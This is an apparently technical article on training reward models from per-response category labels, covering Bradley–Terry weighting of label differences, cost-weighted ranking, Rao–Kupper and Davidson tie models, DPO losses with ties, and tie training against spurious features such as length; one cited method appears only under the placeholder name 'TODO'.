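In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of each of two responses on a five-point scale, then graded how strongly they preferred one over the other. The difference in ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a rating difference of three or four. Yet Wang and colleagues found that pairs made from the ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry models. They give no figures, but suggest that annotators have different expectations when they rate responses one at a time.

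How should the size of a label difference enter the loss? One way to find out is to start from a model of how single labels arise. The adjacent-categories logit model supposes that a better response raises the odds of each category against the one below it by the same factor. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{label } k+1)}{P(\text{label } k)} = a_k + r_i$$

The numbers $a_k$ describe how common each category is and are the same for all responses to the prompt. Suppose the labels of two responses are independent and turn out to be $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the higher. Either $i$ got $a$ and $j$ got $b$, or the reverse. Both outcomes use the same two categories, so the $a_k$ terms cancel, and the odds of the first against the second are $e^{(a-b)(r_i - r_j)}$. Therefore

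$$P(i \text{ has the higher label} \mid \text{labels } a \text{ and } b) = \sigma\big((a-b)(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

The category difference multiplies the reward gap inside the logistic function. With two categories, the difference is always 1, and the formula becomes the log-odds result for good and bad labels. With three categories, a reward gap of 1 means the better response wins 73% of pairs one category apart and 88% of pairs two categories apart.

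None of the hand-set losses has this form. The next table shows how strongly each one pushes the rewards apart for a pair two categories apart (the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens), using $m = 2$ for the margin and the scaled loss and $p = 0.85$ for the soft label:

| Loss | Gap −2 | Gap 0 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Subtracted margin | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
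| Scaled loss | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Soft label | 0.73 | 0.35 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Difference multiplies the gap | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

At a gap of 0, multiplying inside the function and scaling the loss have the same effect. At a gap of 2, the multiplied version barely pushes the gap wider, because the model already gives the better response a 98% chance of winning such a pair. The subtracted margin still pushes at half strength. If labels follow the adjacent-categories model, the margin makes the gaps too wide, because a modest gap in quality is enough to produce a reliable two-category win.

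The formula depends on each step up the scale being worth the same amount. A developer who thinks the step from bad to acceptable is larger than the one from acceptable to good can give the categories unequal scores, such as 0, 5 and 6, and multiply by the difference in scores. The ordered logit model is a common alternative for single labels, but its category terms don't cancel, so it doesn't give an equally simple loss for pairs.

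Few experiments test these losses on data with labels for single responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests them on about 31,000 role-playing examples whose responses are labeled good, normal or bad. Adding a margin to plain Bradley–Terry raised pairwise accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, or from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general preferences. In the second setting, the share of top-scoring responses that were good rose from 51.2% to 53.4%. The gains are consistent but small, and the data also included preferences between responses with the same label, which a developer working from labels alone wouldn't have.

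Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give a reason not to rely on the exact differences. Using scores that language models gave to single responses, they tried several versions of DPO, including one that subtracted the score difference and one that scaled the loss by it. Their own method used only whether one preference was stronger than another, and took the current gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger. One variant beat every other version by about eight percentage points in accuracy on test pairs, without using the size of the differences. Kaufmann and colleagues also use only the order of preference strengths. They infer it from signals such as how fast an annotator responds, and compare those signals only within groups such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, their method matched Bradley–Terry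 with 61–83% of the data.

### How the weights change the order

When weights express stakes, they can change which response the reward model ranks first. Statisticians study this as part of multipartite ranking. The developer sets a cost $c_{ab}$ for ranking a response with label $a$ above one with the higher label $b$, and looks for the scores with the lowest average cost. Lee (2016), in *A Statistical View of Ranking*, presents a theorem by Kazuki Uematsu and Lee that gives the solution for three classes. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are a response's chances of being labelled bad, acceptable and good, the best order is that of

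$$\frac{c_{12}\,p_2 + c_{13}\,p_3}{c_{13}\,p_1 + c_{23}\,p_2}$$

Suppose annotators label one response good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3, and always label a second response acceptable. If all errors have the same weight, the first response scores $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$ and the second scores 1, so the first ranks higher. Suppose instead that errors at the lower boundary, between bad and acceptable, have five times the weight of errors at the upper one. The first response still scores 2.33, because $c_{13}$ cancels, but the second now scores 5 and ranks higher.

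Comparing the gamble directly with the acceptable option gives the same answer. The gamble wins the 70% of the time it turns out good and loses the 30% of the time it turns out bad. With equal weights, its wins total 0.7 and its losses 0.3. With a weight of 5 on the lower boundary, its losses total 1.5 and it ranks below the acceptable option. The order flips once the lower boundary's weight is more than 2.33 times the upper one's, so weights chosen as a minor training detail may determine whether the model prefers gambles.

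Plain Bradley–Terry gives every strict pair a weight of 1 and so favours the gamble. That may be right for a coding assistant whose bad answers are easy to spot, but it probably isn't if "bad" means dangerous medical advice.

Making each cost equal to the difference between two category scores is particularly convenient, because the formula then ranks responses by their average score. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble ranks first, averaging 1.4 to the steady response's 1. With scores of 0, 5 and 6, the steady response ranks first, averaging 5 to the gamble's 4.2. This also works with four or more categories. Lukasik and colleagues note that there is generally no tractable formula for the best order with that many categories, but that costs equal to the category difference are an exception.

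### A cycle on a five-point scale

With three categories, Uematsu and Lee's formula gives a single order that agrees with the weighted result of every separate comparison. With more categories, such an order may not exist. Consider three responses on a five-point scale:

| Response | Labels and their probabilities | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| A | always 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 (0.6) or 5 (0.4) | 3.2 |
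| C | 1 (0.4) or 4 (0.6) | 2.8 |

A beats B whenever B gets a 2, which is 60% of the time. B beats C whenever B gets a 5, and also when B gets a 2 and C gets a 1, for a total of $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. C beats A whenever C gets a 4, which is 60% of the time. So A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This example has no ties or labelling errors.

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent the cycle. If all three pairs appear equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives B a score of about 0.05, A 0 and C about −0.05. The model predicts that B beats A 51% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Every possible order contradicts at least one of the majorities, so pairwise accuracy can't be used to determine which order is right in this case.

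The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects, because frequent pairs get the extra weight that Pukdee and colleagues describe. If A and B appear together ten times as often as the other pairs, A ends up above B.

Weighting each pair by its category difference removes the cycle. A beats B by one category 60% of the time, but B beats A by two categories 40% of the time, so B now leads A by 0.8 to 0.6. B leads C by 1.12 to 0.72, and A leads C by 0.8 to 0.6. Each lead equals the difference between the two items' average labels. Training with the scaled loss then gives scores of about 0.24 for B, 0 for A and −0.24 for C.

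This is an advantage of the scaled loss, but it comes from treating the labels as numbers. If the categories were worth 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the averages would be 4.0 for A, 4.2 for B and 3.0 for C, and the order would stay the same. If they were worth 0, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages would be 8.0, 7.0 and 5.4, and A would come first. If the annotator only meant to rank the categories, the labels don't show which values are right.

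### When every reasonable weighting gives the same order

The order is safe when one response is at least as likely as the other to reach each category or a higher one. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (Clémençon and Achab, 2018) gives the same definition for random quantities, with cut-offs in place of categories.

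Suppose one response is bad, acceptable or good with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and another with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The first has a 90% chance of being at least acceptable, compared with 80% for the second, and a 60% chance of being good, compared with 30%. It therefore ranks higher under any weights that don't shrink as the categories get further apart. Neither the gamble nor the steady response has both advantages, because the steady one is more likely to be at least acceptable and the gamble is more likely to be good.

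If the condition holds for every pair of responses to a prompt, and their labels are independent, no cycle can arise. Bradley–Terry training on the strict pairs also gives the right order if the developer compares all the responses equally often. The better of two responses wins at least as often as the worse one against every other response, and loses no more often, so it can't get the lower score. The gaps between the scores may still be the wrong size.

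Clémençon and Achab prove a related result for labels on a continuous scale. A single order that is best at every cut-off may not exist, but if it does, ranking by average label finds it. *Ranking Data with Ordinal Labels* gives the corresponding condition for ordered classes. The adjacent-categories and ordered logit models both satisfy this condition, because a higher reward raises the probability that the label reaches each cut-off.

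Checking the condition on real data is harder, since it requires the label distribution of each response and most responses get only a few labels. But a developer can look for responses that divide annotators between the top and bottom of the scale. These are the most likely to violate the condition, and the choice of weights also matters most for them.

### Weights that come from counting pairs

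A developer who never chooses any weights still applies some, because the number of pairs depends on how the labels fall. Suppose a prompt has six good responses, one acceptable and one bad. Converting the labels gives 15 ties and 13 strict pairs:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Good over acceptable | 6 |
| Good over bad | 6 |
| Acceptable over bad | 1 |

The boundary between acceptable and bad may matter most, yet only one pair compares those two classes directly. Even if the developer gave that pair a weight of 5, it would count for less than the six pairs of good over acceptable combined.

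The number of responses in each category also affects where the acceptable response scores relative to the others, even when annotators use the same three categories. If all scores start at zero and each comparison moves its winner up and its loser down by one unit, the first step for a prompt with six good responses, one acceptable and one bad moves each good response up by 2, the acceptable one down by 5 and the bad one down by 7. The acceptable response is then 7 units below the good ones and 2 above the bad one. For a prompt with one good response, one acceptable and six bad, it ends up 2 units below the good one and 7 above the bad ones.

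If the labels vary and a Bradley–Terry model fits them, enough training removes this effect, because each pair has its own best gap, which doesn't depend on the counts. But when the labels never vary, no finite gap is best, and the early training steps can have a lasting effect. The counts also matter when the model can't fit every pair, as with the cycle.

Prompts also have unequal influence. Eight responses split 3, 3 and 2 give 21 strict pairs, compared with 13 for the split above, and a prompt whose responses all share one label gives none. Easy questions that a model answers well every time therefore drop out of the training data, however many labels the developer paid for. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of strict pairs gives the remaining prompts equal influence, but doesn't change the ratio of 6 to 6 to 1 within a prompt. To change that ratio, a developer can divide each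 pair's weight by the number of pairs of its type, then apply weights that reflect how much each type of comparison matters.

Sampling can introduce similar weights. In one variant of Chittepu and colleagues' method, every preference appears equally often as the stronger of two. In another, the researchers draw two preferences at random, so strong preferences appear as the stronger one more often. The even version was more accurate on test pairs, but the random version produced a language model whose answers won more comparisons. The even version got more of the weak preferences right, but this did not make up for the strong ones it got wrong.

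### The case for ignoring the size of the difference

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, argue that discarding the size of a preference can produce a more accurate ranking. They compare scoring items by adding up the graded results, so that a win by three counts as 3, with counting every win as 1 and every loss as −1. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the simpler count makes fewer ranking errors, and that its error rate becomes negligible relative to the graded count's.

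In their model, the difference in quality determines who wins, but once the winner is known, the size of the win doesn't depend on that difference. Adding up the sizes therefore only adds noise to the total. In simulations with 40 items and 50 to 500 comparisons of each pair, the simple count was always more accurate than the graded count. With only two items, it overtook the graded count once there were enough comparisons.

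The proof also assumes that there are no ties and that the developer ranks items by counting, which is not how reward models learn. But the assumption about size is the crucial one. Xu and colleagues support their model with basketball scores, film ratings and AI ratings of chatbot answers, which all show that large differences are rarer than small ones. They built the last two datasets by subtracting ratings of single items and dropping the ties, much as a developer converts category labels. That pattern doesn't show that large differences are uninformative, because they could be rare and still be a good sign of a real gap in quality.

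Meta's results suggest that the size of a preference is related to the gap in quality. If it weren't, a reward model should be about equally accurate at every grade. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the accuracy of the helpfulness model in *Llama 2* fell from 80.7% for pairs graded "significantly better" to 67.5% and 60.9% for the next two grades and 54.7% for the weakest. The adjacent-categories model also relates the two, since a larger reward gap makes wide differences more common among the wins. However, Meta's annotators graded pairs, and differences between labels given to single responses may well be noisier.

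If the differences are mostly noise, a developer who weights pairs to reflect the strength of the evidence would do better to stop. But stopping creates a problem for a developer who weights pairs by their stakes, because counting every win as 1 treats the stakes as equal and so ranks the gamble above the steady response. Collecting more comparisons only makes that ranking more certain.

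## Giving ties a probability of their own

No matter how a developer weights the strict pairs, the ties play no part in training. Statisticians were already calling this a waste in the 1960s. Suppose, to borrow an example from Agresti (1992), that a wine-taster tries two brands of chardonnay and can't say which is better. That is evidence that the two are close, but a model with only wins and losses can't use it. The remedy is to treat a tie as a third outcome, with a probability that depends on the reward gap. Chen and colleagues build on the two standard models of this kind, one published by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and the other by Roger Davidson in 1970.

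### Rao–Kupper: a threshold of perception

Rao and Kupper began with a judge whose senses are imperfect. The judge perceives the true reward gap, $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, plus some random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution and the judge always names whichever response seems better, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$. When the perceived difference is smaller than $\alpha$ in either direction, the judge declares a tie. So $y_1$ wins only if the perceived difference is above $\alpha$, and $y_2$ wins only if it is below $-\alpha$:

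$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

The tie gets whatever probability is left. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, this works out as

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

Two equally good responses tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is a half when $\theta = 3$. When $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the model is Bradley–Terry again. (It is also the threshold model that Afsharrad and colleagues apply to graded comparisons, cut down to three grades.)

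### Davidson: Luce's choice axiom

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which the Rao–Kupper model violates. Under this axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. If a judge picks $y_1$ three times as often as $y_2$, adding a "tie" button should take votes from both and leave the ratio at three to one. The odds of a win against a loss must therefore stay at $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap.

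The axiom doesn't determine how common ties are, so Davidson added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). Together the two requirements give

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + \nu}$$

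Equal responses tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so $\nu = 2$ makes them tie half the time. (Chen and colleagues write the constant as $2\nu$, so their value of 1 is a 2 here.)

Under this model, dropping the ties does not distort the gap, because among the comparisons with a winner, $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, exactly as in Bradley–Terry. But the ties do carry some information about the gap, because all pairs share one value of $\nu$. Once the other pairs have fixed $\nu$, an unusually low tie rate between two items is a sign that they are far apart. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists the model's sufficient statistics, the totals that hold all the information the fit uses from the data: each item's wins plus half its ties, and the overall number of ties.

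With only two items, there are no other pairs to fix $\nu$, so ties have no effect on the estimated gap. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, illustrates this with two invented chess records. A player wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none in the first, and wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32 in the second. If a draw counts as half a win, the score is 48 to 24 in both. But the gap in Davidson's model depends only on the ratio of wins to losses, which is 2 in the first record and 4 in the second, so the estimate doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. Edwards considers this undesirable because a long run of draws should suggest that the players are close, and would instead estimate the strengths first, with draws as half-wins, and then fit the tie parameter.

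Davidson's model has one clear advantage over Rao–Kupper. If every item meets every other equally often, its fitted strengths always put the items in the same order as their points totals, counting a tie as half a win. Edwards notes that Rao–Kupper strengths sometimes give a different order.

### What dropping and splitting do to the gap

The table below assumes that two responses have a true gap of 1 and that equal responses would tie half the time. It shows the outcome probabilities under each model, then the gap a developer would get from plain Bradley–Terry training by either dropping the ties or splitting them evenly.

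| Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Gap after dropping | Gap after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 2$ | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the Rao–Kupper row, dropping the ties leaves odds of 0.475 to 0.109, a log-odds gap of 1.47. This gap is too wide because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins than of the stronger one's. Splitting the ties evenly gives the first response $0.475 + 0.208 = 0.683$ of the wins, and the resulting gap of 0.77 is too narrow.

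The 0.50 in the Davidson row is harmless, though it looks like a worse error, because with $\nu = 2$ splitting ties halves every gap exactly. Chess ratings have long counted a draw as half a win. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier chatbot rankings that did the same, then applies both tie models to the problem. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) proves that the chess practice amounts to fitting a tie model in which equal players draw half the time. That model is Davidson's with $\nu = 2$, on a scale half as large. Edwards explains that this works because each game behaves like two hidden Bradley–Terry contests. A player who wins both contests wins the game, and if each player wins one, the game is a draw. With any other value of $\nu$, splitting shrinks some gaps proportionally more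 than others.

### The bias theorem

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, arrive at the figure of 0.77 from a different direction. Most preference datasets have no ties because the annotators had to pick a winner. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator who would have declared a tie picks at random instead. On average each response then gets its outright wins plus half the ties, which is the same as splitting. If the annotators' real judgements follow Rao–Kupper with a gap of $\Delta$, Bradley–Terry training learns

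$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

The second term is the bias. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\theta = 3$ it is −0.23, which reduces the gap from 1 to 0.77. The bias always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so it shrinks the gap. Its size never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, or 0.51 when $\theta = 3$, so it has little effect on large gaps. Very small gaps shrink by a quarter when $\theta = 3$ and by 44% when $\theta = 5$.

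The theorem depends heavily on ties being broken at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge still perceives some difference when it falls below the threshold. If annotators who had to choose followed that faint impression, they would produce Bradley–Terry data with the correct gap, and there would be no bias to correct. The theorem applies when annotators toss a coin or when developers split recorded ties themselves.

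Liu and colleagues correct the bias by inverting the formula, which is possible because each true gap leads to a different biased gap. At each training step, their algorithm takes the network's current gap as $\hat\Delta$, solves for $\Delta$, calculates the bias and shifts the gap inside the Bradley–Terry loss by that amount. They describe the shift as subtracting the bias, but they also liken it to Meta's margin, which shifts the gap in the opposite direction. In the example, the loss is lowest when the number inside the logistic function is 0.77. For the network's own gap to settle at 1, the loss has to subtract 0.23 from it, as a margin would, which means adding the (negative) bias. Subtracting the bias would leave the network's gap at about 0.58.

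In a simulation with known true rewards, Liu and colleagues found that a network trained with Rao–Kupper had smaller errors in its reward gaps than one trained with Bradley–Terry. The advantage was modest, rising from 0.021 at $\theta = 2$ to 0.035 at $\theta = 10$.

All of these errors distort the spacing of the rewards but not their order. Under both tie models, whether the developer drops ties or splits them, the gap that Bradley–Terry training finds for a pair is zero when the true gap is zero and grows as the true gap grows. Both models also rule out the cycles that can arise on a five-point scale. Fang and colleagues explain that if A beats B at least half the time with ties split equally, and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as both of those rates. The distorted gaps don't add up exactly across three or more responses, so a single set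 of scores can only approximate them. But if the developer collects every pair equally often before handling the ties, the better response still gets the higher score, by the same argument as for stochastic dominance.

### Ties that nobody declared

In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge compares two items and declares a tie when they seem too close to separate. Category labels can match without any such comparison, so the frequency of ties relates to reward differently. In both tie models it depends only on the reward gap, but with good and bad labels it also depends on how high or low the two rewards are. For example, if the gap is zero and the labels are independent, two responses that each have a 50% chance of a good label will tie half the time, while two that each have a 99% chance will tie about 98% of the time.

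The exact relationship is surprisingly neat. Let each response's reward be its log-odds of a good label, and let $m$ be the average of the two rewards. From the four label combinations, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions

$$e^{\Delta/2} \;:\; e^{-\Delta/2} \;:\; e^{m} + e^{-m}$$

The first two terms are Davidson's, and the third replaces his $\nu$. So two-category labels follow Davidson's model, except that the tie parameter varies from pair to pair. No constant can fit every pair, because the parameter is 2, its lowest value, when the average log-odds is zero, and 99 when both responses each have a 99% chance of a good label.

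This also answers Edwards's complaint, at least for labels. Independent labels would produce 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 ties on average if the two responses had a two-thirds and a one-third chance of a good label. Davidson's model correctly estimates the log-odds gap between them as 1.39, and the ties don't reduce it.

Chess shows a similar pattern. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) analyzes 19,453 tournament games between players within 200 rating points of each other and finds that, for a given difference in rating, draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose. The effect is more extreme in correspondence chess, where players may use computers. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in a draw, while far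 fewer games between weaker players do. Strong players draw because neither makes a losing mistake, much as two excellent responses tie because neither gives an annotator a reason to mark it bad.

Glickman's model lets the tie parameter change with average strength $m$, as $e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 m}$. Setting $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 1$ gives $e^m$, which nearly matches the label formula when most responses are good. At an average log-odds of 2.2 (a 90% chance of a good label for each response), the label formula gives a tie parameter of 9.11 and Glickman's version gives 9. The match fails when both responses are terrible, because they also tie almost every time but Glickman's version predicts hardly any ties.

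A developer could build the exact formula into the loss. The tie rate would then show how far the responses to a prompt are from the fifty-fifty point, which strict pairs can't show. It wouldn't show the direction, because $e^m + e^{-m}$ is the same for $m$ and $-m$. The developer knows whether each tie was between two good responses or two bad ones, and could give the two kinds of tie separate probabilities. But the model would then be predicting each response's label, and there would be no reason to use pairs.

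With three or more categories, the tie rate also depends on how close the responses are to a category boundary. Two responses that every annotator calls acceptable always tie, but two responses of equal quality on the boundary between acceptable and good, each with an even chance of either label, tie only half the time.

### Three losses with a term for ties

Developers of language models have so far used the simpler versions, with one constant for all pairs. Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO. Their losses use the DPO reward gap, but they work equally well with the gap from a separate reward model. For the Rao–Kupper version, DPO-RK, the loss on a strict pair is

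$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$$

which is the loss with a subtracted margin from *Llama 2*, except that the margin is the same for every pair. On a tie the loss is the negative logarithm of the tie probability:

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \alpha) - \log \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha) - \log(\theta^2 - 1)$$

Widening the gap in either direction lowers one of the first two terms but raises the other, and the total is lowest when the gap is zero. The last term is a constant and has no effect on training unless the developer also learns $\theta$. DPO-D, the Davidson version, likewise uses the negative logarithm of Davidson's win probability for a strict pair and of his tie probability for a tie. Chen and colleagues set the constants by assuming that equal responses tie half the time.

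*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) derives a third loss, also for DPO, by adding a threshold to the Bradley–Terry formula. Its formulas for wins and ties have the same form as those in DPO-RK, so the two methods differ only in the constant $\alpha$. TODO sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, which implies that equal responses tie 24% of the time, while DPO-RK sets it to 1.10. Guo and colleagues report that performance hardly changes for values between 0.1 and 0.8.

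The next table shows how strongly each loss changes the gap. On a strict pair, the loss widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, and on a tie it narrows it towards zero.

| Loss | Strict pair, gap 0 | Strict pair, gap 2 | Tie, gap 0 | Tie, gap 2 | Tie, gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | – | – | – |
| DPO-RK | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TODO | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
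| DPO-D | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

All three stop adjusting a tied pair once its two rewards are equal. Plain DPO can't do this if the dataset records the tie as a win. Guo and colleagues found such a pair in a widely used version of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GPT-4 had scored two near-identical answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois 8.5 each, but the dataset marks one as preferred, so plain DPO would keep pushing their rewards apart.

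The losses differ in how they treat a tie between responses that the model already scores far apart. DPO-RK and TODO reduce the gap with a gradient that approaches 1 as the gap grows, while DPO-D's never exceeds a half. At a gap of 2, one tie cancels more than two wins under DPO-RK and about four under TODO. Giving ties this much weight is reasonable if a judge has compared the responses and found them equal, but much less so if two annotators happened to choose the same label.

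### What the tied training pairs really were

None of these projects used ties declared by human judges. Liu and colleagues came closest, by asking two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model found 847 ties and the other 3,553, so the frequency of declared ties depends greatly on the judge. Chen and colleagues constructed their ties. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and took the two whose automatic quality scores were closest. These ties suit a model based on the reward gap because the researchers selected them for their small gaps in quality score.

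Guo and colleagues counted two responses as tied when their overall quality scores in UltraFeedback were equal. As with category labels, each response was scored separately, but tied responses can differ less in quality under a fine-grained score than under a label like "good". The researchers also chose how many ties to include, from none to 30% of the training pairs, so a tie parameter fitted to such data would partly reflect that choice.

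The effect of using a single constant on coarser labels is easy to calculate. Take the two pairs from the earlier log-odds example, with chances of a good label of 0.9 and 0.5 in one and 0.99 and 0.9 in the other. With unlimited independent labels for each pair on its own, the methods would settle on these gaps:

| Method | 0.9 against 0.5 | 0.99 against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the ties | 2.20 | 2.40 |
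| DPO-D | 1.69 | 0.36 |
| DPO-RK | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| TODO | 0.71 | 0.13 |

Dropping the ties recovers the log-odds gap in both cases. Under the tie models, many ties imply that the responses are nearly equal, so the second pair's gap shrinks to about a fifth of the first pair's. These models still score the better response higher in each pair, so again only the spacing changes.

A developer might even prefer that spacing for "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels, because it roughly follows the differences in the chance of a good label. With "safe" and "unsafe" labels, the same spacing would understate the extra risk from the weaker response in the second pair.

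## Training on ties with half-and-half labels

A developer can train on ties without a tie model by keeping the Bradley–Terry loss and treating each tie as if each response won half the time. This is more useful for improving generalisation than for measuring reward gaps. Strict pairs train a network to score better responses higher, but the network can still use length or tone as a shortcut. A tie between a long answer and an equally good short one is evidence that length should not affect the reward.

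The developer can set a target probability of 0.5, pick the winner at random, or include the pair twice, once in each order. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the first method gives each tie a loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Random labels give the same loss on average. Including both orders doubles it, so each tie then counts as two pairs.

### How a balanced tie fixes the gap

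This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero. It rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.02 at a gap of 4. It pulls the gap towards zero with a strength of $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(\Delta/2)$, which is 0.38 at a gap of 2 and never exceeds a half.

Random labels pull the scores of tied responses together because a label that disagrees with the model has a stronger effect than one that agrees. Suppose the model scores the longer of two tied responses 2 points higher. If the label favors the longer response, training widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, and if it favors the shorter one, training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, use this imbalance to explain why a feature that separates tied responses loses weight over many ties, even though it matches the label half the time.

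The loss on a strict pair keeps falling as the preferred response's reward rises relative to the other's, so the pair only pushes the reward difference in one direction. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a tie confines the weights to a plane, whereas a strict preference only confines them to one side of it.

In the earlier example with four responses, $a$ and $b$ are always labeled good and $c$ and $d$ always bad. With strict pairs alone, a network could lower its loss as easily by scaling up uneven scores as by evening them out. Adding the ties $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ rules out the scaling. If $a$ and $b$ are 2 apart, their tie pulls them together with a strength of 0.38, while a strict pair with a gap of 7 pushes apart with a strength of only 0.001.

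To bring the scores of $a$ and $b$ closer, a real network has to change how it uses a feature that differs between the two responses, which also changes the scores of other responses. The change is helpful if the feature is length and harmful if it is accuracy.

### How strict pairs give weight to spurious features

Moya and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model. Each response has causal features, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones. The reward is a weighted sum of both. They assume that changing only the spurious features would not change anyone's preference, and that reward gaps are small enough to approximate the logistic curve with a straight line. They work with DPO, but the results also apply to a reward model.

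With one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, a reward model trained on strict pairs gives length a weight of

$$w_\ell = 2\,\frac{S_{qq}\,m_\ell - S_{q\ell}\,m_q}{S_{qq}\,S_{\ell\ell} - S_{q\ell}^2}$$

Here $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ are the average amounts by which preferred responses exceed rejected ones in quality and length. $S_{qq}$ and $S_{\ell\ell}$ are the averages of the squared quality and length differences, and $S_{q\ell}$ is the average of the product of the two differences.

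A spurious weight can arise from the formula in two ways. Suppose that $S_{qq}$ and $S_{\ell\ell}$ are both 1 and that preferred responses are better by 0.10 on average. If length is unrelated to quality but preferred responses happen to be longer by 0.08, length gets a weight of 0.16, nearly as much as the 0.20 for quality. Moya and colleagues call this mean spurious bias.

The other route is correlation leakage. If $S_{q\ell}$ is 0.5 but preferred responses are no longer than rejected ones on average, length gets a weight of −0.13. The best fit penalizes length because longer responses tend to be better in this data, yet the preferred ones aren't longer. When the correlation is 0.5 and preferred responses have an average length advantage of 0.08, the two routes partly offset each other and the weight is 0.08.

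More strict pairs from the same source don't remove this weight. The formula uses population averages, so a larger sample only estimates the same weight more precisely. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall in a new setting into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and a shift error, which doesn't. The shift error does harm only if the link between length and quality changes after training.

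Under the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, with an important exception. In the last example, the weight would be exactly zero if preferred responses were longer by 0.05 instead of 0.08. The two routes cancel whenever preferences depend only on quality, the model observes quality exactly, and the average length difference is proportional to the quality difference. So a correlation between length and quality isn't enough to produce a spurious weight.

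The cancellation fails when the model measures quality imperfectly, because length then adds information about the part of quality that the model misses. Real reward models presumably do measure quality imperfectly. But the shortcut then also improves predictions on the training distribution, so removing it may reduce accuracy there somewhat.

### What adding ties does to the weights

Suppose a developer adds ties between responses of equal quality but different length, and labels them at random. The labels don't favour either response on average. In the formula, the ties mainly increase squared length differences relative to everything else.

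In the example with a length weight of 0.08, if 30% of the training pairs are ties whose squared length differences average 5, the length weight falls to 0.02. The weight on quality rises from 0.16 to 0.19, close to the 0.20 it would have if the model had no access to length.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version. If the ties match exactly on causal features and have random labels, adding them doesn't increase the variation in reward that comes from spurious features, and usually reduces it. The proof needs one more assumption, which rules out sets of ties that would strengthen the pull towards spurious features through their correlations with causal ones. When the spurious features vary equally in every direction, the share of the spurious weight that remains is at most

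$$\frac{\alpha\,v_{\text{strict}}}{\alpha\,v_{\text{strict}} + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}$$

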